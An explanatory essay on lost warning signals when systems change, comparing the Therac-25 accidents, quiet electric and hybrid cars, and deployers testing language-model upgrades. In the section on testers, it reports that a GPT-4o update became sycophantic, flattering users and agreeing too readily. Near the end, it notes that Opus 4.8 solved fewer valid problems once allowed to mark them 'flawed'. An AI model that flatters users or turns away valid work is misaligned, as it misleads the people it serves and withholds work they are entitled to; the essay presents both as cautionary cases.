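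A quick correction at the keyboard could cause this. If an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and fixed the entry within the roughly eight seconds the machine took to set its magnets, the part of the program that controlled the beam could miss the correction. It then kept the X-ray settings, while another part read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and nothing checked that the beam and the turntable matched.

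The University of Chicago used a Therac-20 to train students. When a new class started, fuses could blow and breakers trip three times a week, and then the trouble might disappear for months. After accidents with the Therac-25 in Tyler, Texas, the Chicago physicist Frank Borger experimented with the controls and found that certain ways of editing a prescription blew the fuses. New students made many unusual edits, which triggered the same bug that the Therac-25 had. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off each time, so nobody was hurt.

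The blown fuses did track the software fault, but nobody had relied on them as a sign of it. Fuses had been blowing ever since the centre acquired the machine, and Borger worked out the cause only after the Tyler accidents. The circuits protected patients whether or not anyone understood why the fuses blew. An earlier investigation might have exposed the bug, but AECL dismissed much clearer reports of trouble, so it might not have acted on a report of blown fuses either.

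AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

### Error messages that operators learned to dismiss

The Therac-25 did have designed signals. When it detected a problem, it either suspended the treatment, which forced a full reset, or paused it. After a pause, the operator could continue by pressing "P", up to five times. Some messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual didn't explain the numbers.

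These messages were frequent and usually harmless. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to them. Her training had also given her the impression that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

The Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and three of them died of the effects. Leveson and Turner describe what the console showed in four of the accidents.

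| Accident | Console | Operator's response |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, July 1985 | "H-tilt", no dose, pause | Pressed "P" four times |
| Tyler, March 1986 | "Malfunction 54", 6 of 202 dose units, pause | Pressed "P" once |
| Tyler, April 1986 | "Malfunction 54" | Heard the patient and went in |
| Yakima, January 1987 | No dose, a brief message, pause | Pressed "P" once |

The machine stopped in all four cases, so the signal had a high hit rate as far as the records show. But harmless pauses were so common that the signal was nearly useless. The Tyler clinic had used its machine for two years before its first accident. If the machine paused ten times per working day (an invented figure), the staff would have seen about 5,000 harmless pauses before the first dangerous one.

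The dose display was also misleading. The intense beam overloaded the ion chambers, which measure the dose, so they gave a low reading. In the first Tyler accident the operator saw a severe underdose, so pressing "P" to deliver the rest made sense. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she didn't know the patient was getting up to look for help when the second dose hit him.

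Three weeks later the intercom was working, and the same operator heard a loud noise and the patient moaning and ran into the room. The patient had heard a sizzling sound like frying eggs, which an AECL engineer attributed to the overloaded ion chambers. The noise from these sensors was therefore a better clue than their reading, but it came too late because the first dose was fatal. Even a well-understood message could only have prevented a second dose, whereas the Therac-20's circuits prevented the first.

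AECL's reassurances made the remaining signs easier to dismiss. After the Hamilton accident, the company blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It changed the design and claimed that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". That December, a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed the burn came from an overdose because AECL had just installed the new safety devices. AECL also told the hospital that no malfunction could have caused the injury.

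The second Yakima overdose came from a different bug. A counter that could hold values only up to 255 returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and the program skipped its check of the turntable whenever the counter was zero. If the operator gave the "set" command at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position. The patient should have received 86 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) but may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

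The final repair plan, dated July 1987, restored independent protection and replaced the codes with meaningful messages. A hardware circuit would cut the beam after one abnormal pulse, and a new sensor would show the turntable's position. Operators would have to re-enter the prescription after any dose-related interruption. Canada's radiation protection bureau had asked in November 1985 for dose-rate malfunctions to end the treatment, but AECL had only cut the number of retries from five to three.

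Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on a single cause, and also point to poor software engineering, weak follow-up of incidents and unrealistic risk estimates. Still, the Therac-20 is an unusually good comparison because it had the same editing bug and no injuries. The accidents did not end the practice of replacing hardware backups with software. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson wrote that software often controls even the hardware backups that remain.

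### Engine noise and pedestrian crashes

Engine noise is a by-product of burning fuel, but pedestrians use it to judge whether a car is coming and when it will arrive. It matters most at low speed, because above about 30 km/h tyre noise is louder than the engine, as *New Risk Situations Related to Low Noise from Electric Vehicles* explains. Hybrids typically start on battery power, so they can be quiet at the speeds where the engine would otherwise be the main warning.

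The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looked for an effect in crash records from 16 states. It compared hybrid and electric vehicles, nearly all hybrids in the early data, with vehicles that had ordinary engines. An odds ratio above 1 means that a larger share of the hybrid and electric vehicles had hit a pedestrian. NHTSA's *Updated Analysis of Pedestrian and Pedalcyclist Crashes With Hybrid Vehicles* (2017) gives these estimates:

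| Analysis | Pedestrian crashes, hybrid or electric | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, five models | 77 | 1.40 |
| 2011, the same five models | 186 | 1.35 |
| 2011, all models | 244 | 1.22 |
| 2017, all models | 420 | 1.20 |

The underlying difference in the second row is small. According to *Incidence Rates of Pedestrian and Bicyclist Crashes by Hybrid Electric Passenger Vehicles*, 186 of 24,297 hybrids (0.77%) had been in a pedestrian crash, as had 5,699 of about a million comparable Hondas and Toyotas with ordinary engines (0.57%).

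In the 2017 analysis, the odds ratio rose to 1.52 when NHTSA counted only low-speed manoeuvres, which fits the idea that quietness was the cause. It fell to about 1.17 when adjusted for factors such as city size and vehicle age. But the samples include only vehicles that had crashed, so the ratios don't measure risk per mile. A type of car that had fewer crashes of other kinds would have a higher ratio even if it hit no more pedestrians.

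Edwards, Moore and Higgins, in *Pedestrian safety on the road to net zero*, compared injury rates per mile driven instead. In Great Britain from 2013 to 2017, electric and hybrid cars injured 5.16 pedestrians per 100 million miles, compared with 2.40 for petrol and diesel cars. In urban areas the rates were 12.9 and 4.78, a ratio of 2.7. In rural areas they were 0.47 and 0.52, which is not a clear difference. The paper also says that electric and hybrid cars were three times as dangerous in urban areas, but that figure matches the urban ratio divided by the rural one, rather than the urban ratio itself.

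Towns have more background noise, so a quiet car may be harder to hear there. But the records lacked the car's engine type for 24% of the casualties. If all those cars had petrol or diesel engines, the overall ratio would fall from 2.15 to 1.63. Edwards and colleagues also suspect that younger drivers, who crash more often, were more likely to choose electric cars.

A later British study separated hybrids from fully electric cars. Wadud (2025), in *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles*, calculated these casualty rates per billion miles:

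| Type of car | 2014–18 | 2019–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully electric | 137.2 | 57.8 | −58% |
| Hybrid | 201.6 | 120.1 | −40% |
| Petrol or diesel | 73.6 | 58.9 | −20% |

In the later period, electric cars were no more likely to injure a pedestrian than petrol and diesel cars (ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.08). Hybrids still injured pedestrians at about twice the rate of either.

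This makes it harder to blame quietness for the hybrids' record. If quietness were the cause, fully electric cars should have been at least as dangerous, because they never have engine noise and hybrids sometimes do. However, the electric cars were newer and more likely to have warning sounds and automatic braking, which may have offset the risk.

Wadud suggests that taxis explain part of the difference. Many British hybrids are taxis or private hire cars, which cover three to four times the mileage of a private car, mostly in towns. The study may therefore have underestimated hybrids' mileage and overestimated their casualty rate. The same problem probably affects the results of Edwards and colleagues, who also included taxis and took their mileage from a travel survey. In 2017, 0.12% of British cars were fully electric and 1.23% were hybrids, so the earlier study was mainly about hybrids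 too.

The ratios in the two British studies are more comparable than the rates. Edwards and colleagues' rate for petrol and diesel cars works out at 24 per billion miles, about a third of Wadud's for nearly the same years. Much of the gap seems to come from different mileage estimates.

### Artificial warning sounds

Regulators acted before the crash evidence was settled. NHTSA's *Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2016) requires these vehicles to emit a sound at speeds up to 30 km/h, in reverse, and when stationary but not parked. The rule sets minimum sound levels in particular frequency bands so people can hear the sound over background noise. Above 30 km/h, tyres and airflow make enough noise without an added sound, according to the Federal Register (2022).

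Since 2021, the EU has required all newly registered electric vehicles to have an acoustic vehicle alerting system (AVAS), according to *Perception of electric vehicles with AVAS* by UDV, the accident research body of Germany's insurers. The system must make a warning sound at speeds up to 20 km/h and in reverse.

NHTSA forecast that pedestrians and cyclists would suffer 2,464 injuries over the lifetime of the 2020 model-year fleet because they could not hear these vehicles. It expected the sounds required by the US rule to prevent 2,390 of those injuries. The forecast depended on the assumptions that most of the difference in crash rates came from hearing and that an artificial sound would work almost as well as an engine.

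UDV's experiment casts doubt on the second assumption. In a virtual street with recorded car sounds, 69 people judged when an approaching car would reach them and whether they could cross first. The cars were a petrol Kia and an electric Kia with its warning sound switched on or off. At constant speed, people's judgments hardly differed between the cars. When the electric car accelerated, people expected it to arrive later than it did, and they made riskier decisions to cross. The warning sound helped, but people still judged the petrol car most accurately.

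All the participants had normal sight and could see the approaching car, so the constant-speed result doesn't show that blind pedestrians, or people looking the other way, would manage as well without engine noise.

Evidence from real crashes is weaker. Wadud compared casualty rates in two periods. Britain began requiring warning sounds on new models of electric and hybrid cars in July 2019, early in the second period. Between the two periods, rates fell much more for these cars than for petrol and diesel cars. Wadud concludes that the sounds probably contributed, but cautions that the early rates for electric cars were volatile.

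The timing is another reason for caution about attributing the falls to the rule. The rate for electric cars dropped from 132 in 2018 to 84 in 2019, although the rule was in force for only half of 2019 and covered only new models. The largest fall for hybrids, from 182 to 127, came in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted traffic. Wadud recommends comparing crashes by speed, since a warning sound should mainly prevent crashes at low speed.

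### Why unplanned warnings are hard to list

Pedestrians learn more from an engine's sound than that a car is nearby, and the rules replace only some of that information. The EU rule requires at least one tone to change in pitch with speed, by an average of 0.8% per km/h. UDV found that this gave people too little information about acceleration, and the official test covers only constant speeds. NHTSA had proposed a similar change in pitch but in the end required only that the sound get louder as the car speeds up. Pedestrians may also use cues they can't name, which regulators wouldn't know to specify.

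Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, attributes the trouble with automated systems to inappropriate feedback and interaction rather than to too much automation. The Therac-25 fits this description. Its computer could have run the treatment and still given the operator an independent measurement of the dose. Instead, it gave her a low reading and a code she couldn't interpret.

Researchers may have to watch people work to find out which cues they use. A talk abstract from the Krasnow Institute describes a study of two Canadian nuclear plants, one with a mostly analogue control room and the other with a somewhat more computerized one. The researchers observed and interviewed operators during normal operation to find undocumented practices. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* reports that operators had developed their own strategies to make monitoring easier. A designer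 who worked only from the official procedures could remove something those strategies depended on.

Interviews would not have revealed what Chicago's blown fuses meant, though, because nobody there knew yet. A list of the signals people rely on also leaves out signals they have noticed but not understood.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

The Therac-20 is closest to the coding cases because its circuits stopped the beam much as a crash stops a program. An upgrade that lets the process continue can turn a nuisance into a hidden error. Hedges and long answers, by contrast, help only if somebody notices them and checks the answer, so losing them should matter less where monitors were already ignoring them.

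Electric cars are a better comparison for warnings designed to replace lost ones. Refusal codes report only events the provider has defined, just as the sounds required of electric cars leave out much of what engine noise reveals about acceleration. But a car can produce its warning reliably because its speed is easy to measure. There is no comparable measurement of whether a language model's answer is wrong, so a provider can't simply attach a warning to every error.

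The physical signals also had stable causes. Engines make noise because they burn fuel, so a pedestrian who learned the sound from one make of car could use it with another. Certain keystrokes blew the Therac-20's fuses, so Borger could trace the fault by experiment. The meaning of a model's hedges, by contrast, depends on its training, its prompt and, as Liu and Cohan found, the task, so it can change with every version.

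The US rule also requires all vehicles of the same make, model and model year to use the same alert hardware and software. Language model providers don't guarantee a consistent way of expressing doubt, and pointing an alias to a new model can change it for every user of that alias at once.

The faster pace also makes the harm harder to measure. Wadud's comparison used five years of police records (2019–23) and 996 pedestrians injured by electric cars. A provider may retire a model snapshot after little more than a year, and most deployers have nothing like police records for the errors they miss.

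## How deployers learn of a model change and test for lost signals

Without anything like police records, a deployer has to look for lost signals itself, and it first has to know that the model has changed. A change is easy to notice when old code stops working, but harder when every request still succeeds.

### Changes that raise no error

Claude Opus 4.7 made both kinds of change to the same setting. When a developer had Opus 4.6 reason before answering, the response included a summary of that reasoning. Opus 4.7 still returns the block that used to hold the summary, but the block is empty unless the developer asks for the text. Anthropic's *Migration guide* calls this "a silent change". An older way of switching on reasoning, with a fixed token budget, now causes a 400 error. A developer who used it would correct that line, see requests succeed again and perhaps not notice that the summaries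 were gone. A developer already using the newer method would get no error.

Anyone who read the summaries for signs of trouble can no longer do so. For example, a reviewer might have looked for remarks such as "the contract gives no date, so I'll assume March". A program that searched for the word "assume" would find nothing in an empty block. Anthropic gives no figures on how often the summaries revealed a mistake, so the size of the loss is unknown.

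Deployers can bring the summaries back with one extra setting. They also pay for the hidden reasoning as output tokens, so they can still estimate its length from the token count. That could help on tasks where long reasoning is a sign of error, as it was in the mathematics tests.

By default, Claude Opus 5.5 also hides the short notes it writes between tool calls during long tasks, which now arrive in the same kind of empty block. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, an application that shows the notes to users "goes quiet between tool calls, with no error". A person watching an agent work might have learned from such a note that a test had failed or a file was missing.

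Deployers can also lose visible checks by following sensible advice. Anthropic tells developers who move to Opus 5 to delete old instructions for the model to verify its work, because it does this unprompted and the instructions make it check too much. But if an instruction also made the model list its checks in the answer, deleting it may remove that list.

*Model Migration Guide*, a copy of Anthropic's instructions for coding agents, covers a similar loss. The 4.6 models may skip the summary that earlier models wrote after using a tool, so *Model Migration Guide* suggests a prompt for developers who rely on those summaries "for visibility". Its final check is a single test request, which can show that the code runs but not whether wrong answers still come with a warning signal.

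### What providers promise about style

OpenAI's Model Spec is the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized it around five values, a change it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI also retired much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version's sections on formatting and on a warm, empathetic default tone.

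One of the five values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. OpenAI therefore still wants its models to express doubt, but this value doesn't specify which words they should use or how unsure they must be before expressing it. A model could comply with a "probably", a percentage or a paragraph of caveats, and a script that searches for "probably" would detect only the first. OpenAI also acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully follow the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report.

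Deployers probably lost little when the guidance was retired, because the old version, too, described how OpenAI wanted its models to sound. That doesn't guarantee that a hedge will mark a wrong answer. Anthropic warns that the prose style of any new model may shift, and advises developers whose products depend on a particular voice to retest their style prompts.

### Faults that users noticed first

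In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that it was getting worse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, who wrote that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". Some users suspected that Anthropic had weakened the model on purpose to save money or computing power. Anthropic denied diverting computing power to other projects. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

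- On 4 March it lowered the default effort setting from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it tried to save users money by clearing old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning at every later turn as well, so the model lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
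- On 16 April it told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but at first it could not tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither its employees' own use nor its tests reproduced the faults. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The reasoning bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. A separate change to how the program displayed thinking hid the bug in most of the sessions where Anthropic might have caught it. The company credited the diagnosis to users who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

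The case shows that users can notice a change weeks before a provider's tests confirm it. These users had visible symptoms to report, such as forgetfulness and repetition. A user would find it much harder to report that wrong answers had stopped sounding hesitant. The case doesn't show that a model upgrade removed a signal, because the faults were in a product and requests sent directly to the model through the API were unaffected.

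The word limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic's account is about coding quality, but a 25-word limit also leaves little room for caveats. The company has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt (the model's standing instructions), and to have more of its employees use the public version.

### Migration after the old model has stopped answering

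A deployer can compare two versions only while the provider still serves both, and many deployers start too late. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026, not the Kim who tested hedges on medical questions) searched GitHub for changes that moved open-source applications off retired models and found 22,555 in 17,703 projects from 2024 to 2026. Of these changes, 5,139 matched an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down.

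An estimated 82% of migrations from those models came after the shutdown date, and the median delay across all the migrations was 39 days. Kim corrected the first figure from 72%, using a sample of 300 changes that two people had labelled by hand. They found that only 62% of the changes were real migrations, and many of the others just updated a list of models.

A late migration doesn't always mean that a product broke. The labellers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a live product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and most of the rest as tidying. By these figures, about a third of all migrations were clearly repairs to something that had stopped working.

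Longer notice generally helped, as the following examples show.

| Retired model or service | Notice | Migrated after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 days | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 days | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 days | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 days | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 days | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 days | 97% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 days | 14% |

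Kim's statistical model implies that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by 61% to 65%. But notice can't be the whole explanation, because two OpenAI models with six months' notice had rates of 59% and 97%. The Assistants API is also unusual because developers had to rewrite code to leave it, instead of changing a model's name, and this may have made them plan ahead.

Late migration is a particular problem for anyone who relies on informal signals, because nobody can query the old model once it is gone. A deployer that saved no outputs can then never measure the old hit rate. Few deployers seem to try to measure it. Only 4.5% of the changes mentioned a set of evaluation or regression tests, which compare new results with old ones, although 11% added a line of checking code.

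Some deployers even missed the 404 error that a retired model returns. In 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8%), the application's error handling had replaced the error with something that could pass for a result, such as an apologetic chat message or an empty value. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Kim recommends letting such errors stop the program and automatically checking the model names in the code against the providers' retirement dates.

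Many GitHub projects are hobbies, and a company with paying customers may react faster. But popular projects were late about as often as those that nobody had bookmarked. Experience didn't seem to help much either. Among 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, 73% of the changes came after shutdown, both for the first retirement and for later ones.

### Why one test run is not enough

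Deployers that do test a new model often rely on its overall score. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured what such scores miss when a deployer moves between GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 900 public test questions: 500 on graduate-level knowledge, 100 on olympiad mathematics and 300 on following exact instructions. Each model answered every question 50 times, for a total of 135,000 answers.

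The repetition was necessary because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose two versions both get a question right 60% of the time. If a tester asks each version once, there is a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) that the old one will be right and the new one wrong. The update will then seem to have broken something, even though the success rate is the same. The typical random error in the difference between the two versions' success rates can be as large as 32 percentage points with five answers from each, but is at most 10 points with 50 answers from each.

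Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 points and a statistical test showed that the change was unlikely to be due to chance. They also adjusted for the number of questions, since a few out of hundreds will look significant by luck. To check the method, they pooled the 100 answers that two versions gave to each question, randomly split them into "old" and "new", and repeated the analysis. They found no reliable changes in 1,000 rounds, so the changes in the real data were very unlikely to be noise.

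The table shows the two successive upgrades. The overall change is in percentage points, and the last two columns give percentages of questions.

| Upgrade | Test | Overall change | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
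| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

The first upgrade raised all three scores, so a deployer that looked only at scores would have accepted it, even though the new model did reliably worse on 5% to 8% of the questions. These shares are probably higher than they would be in routine work, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were neither always right nor always wrong.

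A single run would have been a poor substitute. Across all the comparisons, including the direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, it would have shown 175 changes from right to wrong. Only 87 of those were reliable declines, and it would have missed 115 others.

The drop in Sol's score for following instructions came almost entirely from formatting. Under lenient marking, which ignores small formatting errors, the drop was 0.04 points instead of 3.9. Answers that were wrong even under lenient marking stayed at 30%, while answers that failed only on formatting rose from 5% to 9%. This upgrade would cause more errors in a program that needs an exact format, but a person reading the answers would hardly notice it.

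The study measured whether answers were right, so it can't show whether hedges disappeared, but its figures on refusals and length are relevant to informal signals. Only ten of the 135,000 answers were refusals, so a monitor watching for them would have learned almost nothing. On the mathematics problems, the longest 5% of GPT-5.4's runs used more than 20,779 tokens, but with GPT-5.5 that threshold fell to 8,751. A rule that flagged runs above 10,000 tokens would have flagged fewer than one in 20 after the upgrade, although GPT-5.5 still got 47% of the mathematics problems wrong. Xu and Wu published every answer, so other researchers could count the hedges in each version's right and wrong answers.

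### Predicting which answers an update will break

If a deployer knew which questions an upgraded model was likely to start getting wrong, it could send them to a person or to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal that would identify these questions. They studied five updates between small open models of the same family, plus a sixth in which the new model was far stronger, using multiple-choice, mathematics and programming questions.

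Some signals came from one model, such as the new model's confidence in its answer. Others compared the two versions, such as how much more probability the new model assigned to its own answer than the old model did. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. Comparing the versions helped most often on harder mathematics and code, where a single wrong line can make a fluent, confident answer fail. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several comparisons between versions rarely beat using the best one alone.

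A deployer would also get weaker results than the main figures suggest. Among the questions that the old model had got right on one multiple-choice test, Sheng and Lu found that the new model's confidence separated those it now got wrong from those it still got right well, with a ROC-AUC of 82% to 85%. But a deployer usually doesn't know which questions the old model got right. Over all the questions, the ROC-AUC for detecting broken answers fell to between 59% and 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A likely reason is that a model also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong.

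Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Of the three cases they discuss, only one gave a clear overall gain, of 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems, or about three problems. Switching back fixes some answers but loses others that only the new model gets right.

Most commercial providers don't give deployers the internal data that these signals require, and the old model is available only until the provider retires it. Switching back to it in the middle of a conversation can also silently lose information. According to Anthropic, if a deployer moves a conversation from Opus 5.5 to an older Claude model, the API drops Opus 5.5's earlier reasoning and the request still succeeds.

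### When testers disagree with the test results

People who try a new model may notice something that no test covers. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In an account published that May, OpenAI wrote that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive results, and later called that decision wrong. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

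A model's disagreement can be an informal warning signal. If a model usually objects to bad plans, a user may take its approval as a sign that her plan is sound. A sycophantic model approves of good and bad plans alike, so she can't use its approval to judge her plan. A trial that measures what users like won't detect this loss and may even favor the sycophantic model, since most people prefer agreement.

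OpenAI said afterwards that it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the figures looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be small.

A tester's impression is weak evidence by itself, because people can dislike a new model for being unfamiliar. It is mainly useful for suggesting what to measure. If a tester finds the new model "too sure of itself", the deployer can count how often the old and new models hedge in right answers and in wrong ones.

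### A procedure for finding lost signals

A deployer can combine these methods to test its own signals, though the combination is untested. It first needs a list of the signals in use. Developers can search their code for length limits, confidence thresholds and refusal phrases. Human reviewers may not be able to name their cues, so the deployer can ask them to spend a week noting what made them check each output.

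Next, the deployer runs the same questions through both versions. Questions drawn only from known past errors give a biased picture of the old model. In the invented upgrade at the start, the user found 14 errors, all because they carried the signal, and missed six. If she tested the old model only on those 14, its hit rate would appear to be 100% instead of 70%. She also has to check a random sample of old outputs that carried no signal. And she needs questions that the old model got right, because the new model may fail on some of them.

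Someone then marks the answers, without knowing which version wrote them, and recomputes the hit rate and false alarm rate for each. A set of 500 questions with the error rates from the same example would give these results:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong answers with the signal | 70 | 10 |
| Hit rate, with 95% margin of error | 70% ± 9 | 20% ± 11 |
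| Right answers with the signal | 40 of 400 | 9 of 450 |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 2% |

A fall from 70% to 20% would be clear in a test of this size, but a fall from 70% to 60% could be chance. A more accurate model needs a longer test because it makes fewer errors. A model that is wrong 2% of the time would make only about ten errors on 500 questions. The deployer doesn't need to ask each question 50 times, as Xu and Wu did because they judged every question separately. A hit rate is an average over many questions, so adding questions usually improves the estimate more than repeating them.

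During the notice period, the deployer can also send its real work to both versions and use only the old one's answers. Real requests may reveal behaviour that test questions don't. When a question has one right answer and the versions disagree, at least one is wrong, so disagreements are worth checking. The comparison misses errors that both versions make in the same way. The deployer should save the old version's answers, because it can't produce more after the shutdown. Providers can take similar precautions. After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic promised gradual releases and longer monitoring for changes that might make the model less capable.

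After the switch, somebody has to check a random sample of the outputs that carry no signal. If about 8% of them are wrong, as in the example, checking 700 is enough to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. If 300 checks turn up no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%.

The last step is to replace lost signals with explicit ones. Sometimes a setting is enough, as with the summaries of reasoning. Otherwise, the deployer can let the model mark impossible problems with a status such as "flawed", or make it quote evidence that a program can check, as Variance did. The deployer also needs to test the replacement on valid cases, because Opus 4.8 solved fewer valid engineering problems once it could use the "flawed" status.

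### Costs, and the case for simply upgrading

Model fees are usually the smaller part of the cost. Xu and Wu collected 45,000 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol. The same number of tokens would cost about $1,100 at Claude Opus 5.5's prices, or half that with batch processing. This estimate is rough because the two models split text into tokens differently.

Paying people to check the answers costs more. At five minutes per answer, marking 500 questions from two versions takes about 83 hours, and auditing 700 unsignalled outputs takes another 58. A medical or legal answer could take far longer to check. Kim gives Anthropic's minimum notice as 60 days, which is enough if the deployer starts soon after the announcement. The two weeks that OpenAI allows for some preview models leave little time for any of this work.

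Many deployers would do better to skip most of this and adopt the better model. If the old signals were as weak as the hedges in the exam questions, even a modest gain in accuracy makes up for losing them. Delaying the switch also lets more errors through. If the old model leaves six missed errors per 100 outputs and the new one leaves four, a deployer that handles 5,000 outputs a week would let through 400 extra errors by keeping the old model during a four-week test. When mistakes do little harm, as in drafts that their author will reread anyway, 140 hours of checking is hard to justify.

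This argument depends on the new model being better at the deployer's own work, which a higher version number doesn't guarantee. Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 on two of the three tests that Xu and Wu used. As a low-effort compromise, the deployer can save a few hundred of the old model's answers before that model shuts down, switch, and check 300 of the new model's outputs that carry no warning signal in the first few weeks. The checks would take about 25 hours. The deployer can stop there if it finds few errors, and if it finds many, it can use the saved answers to work out which signals it has lost.
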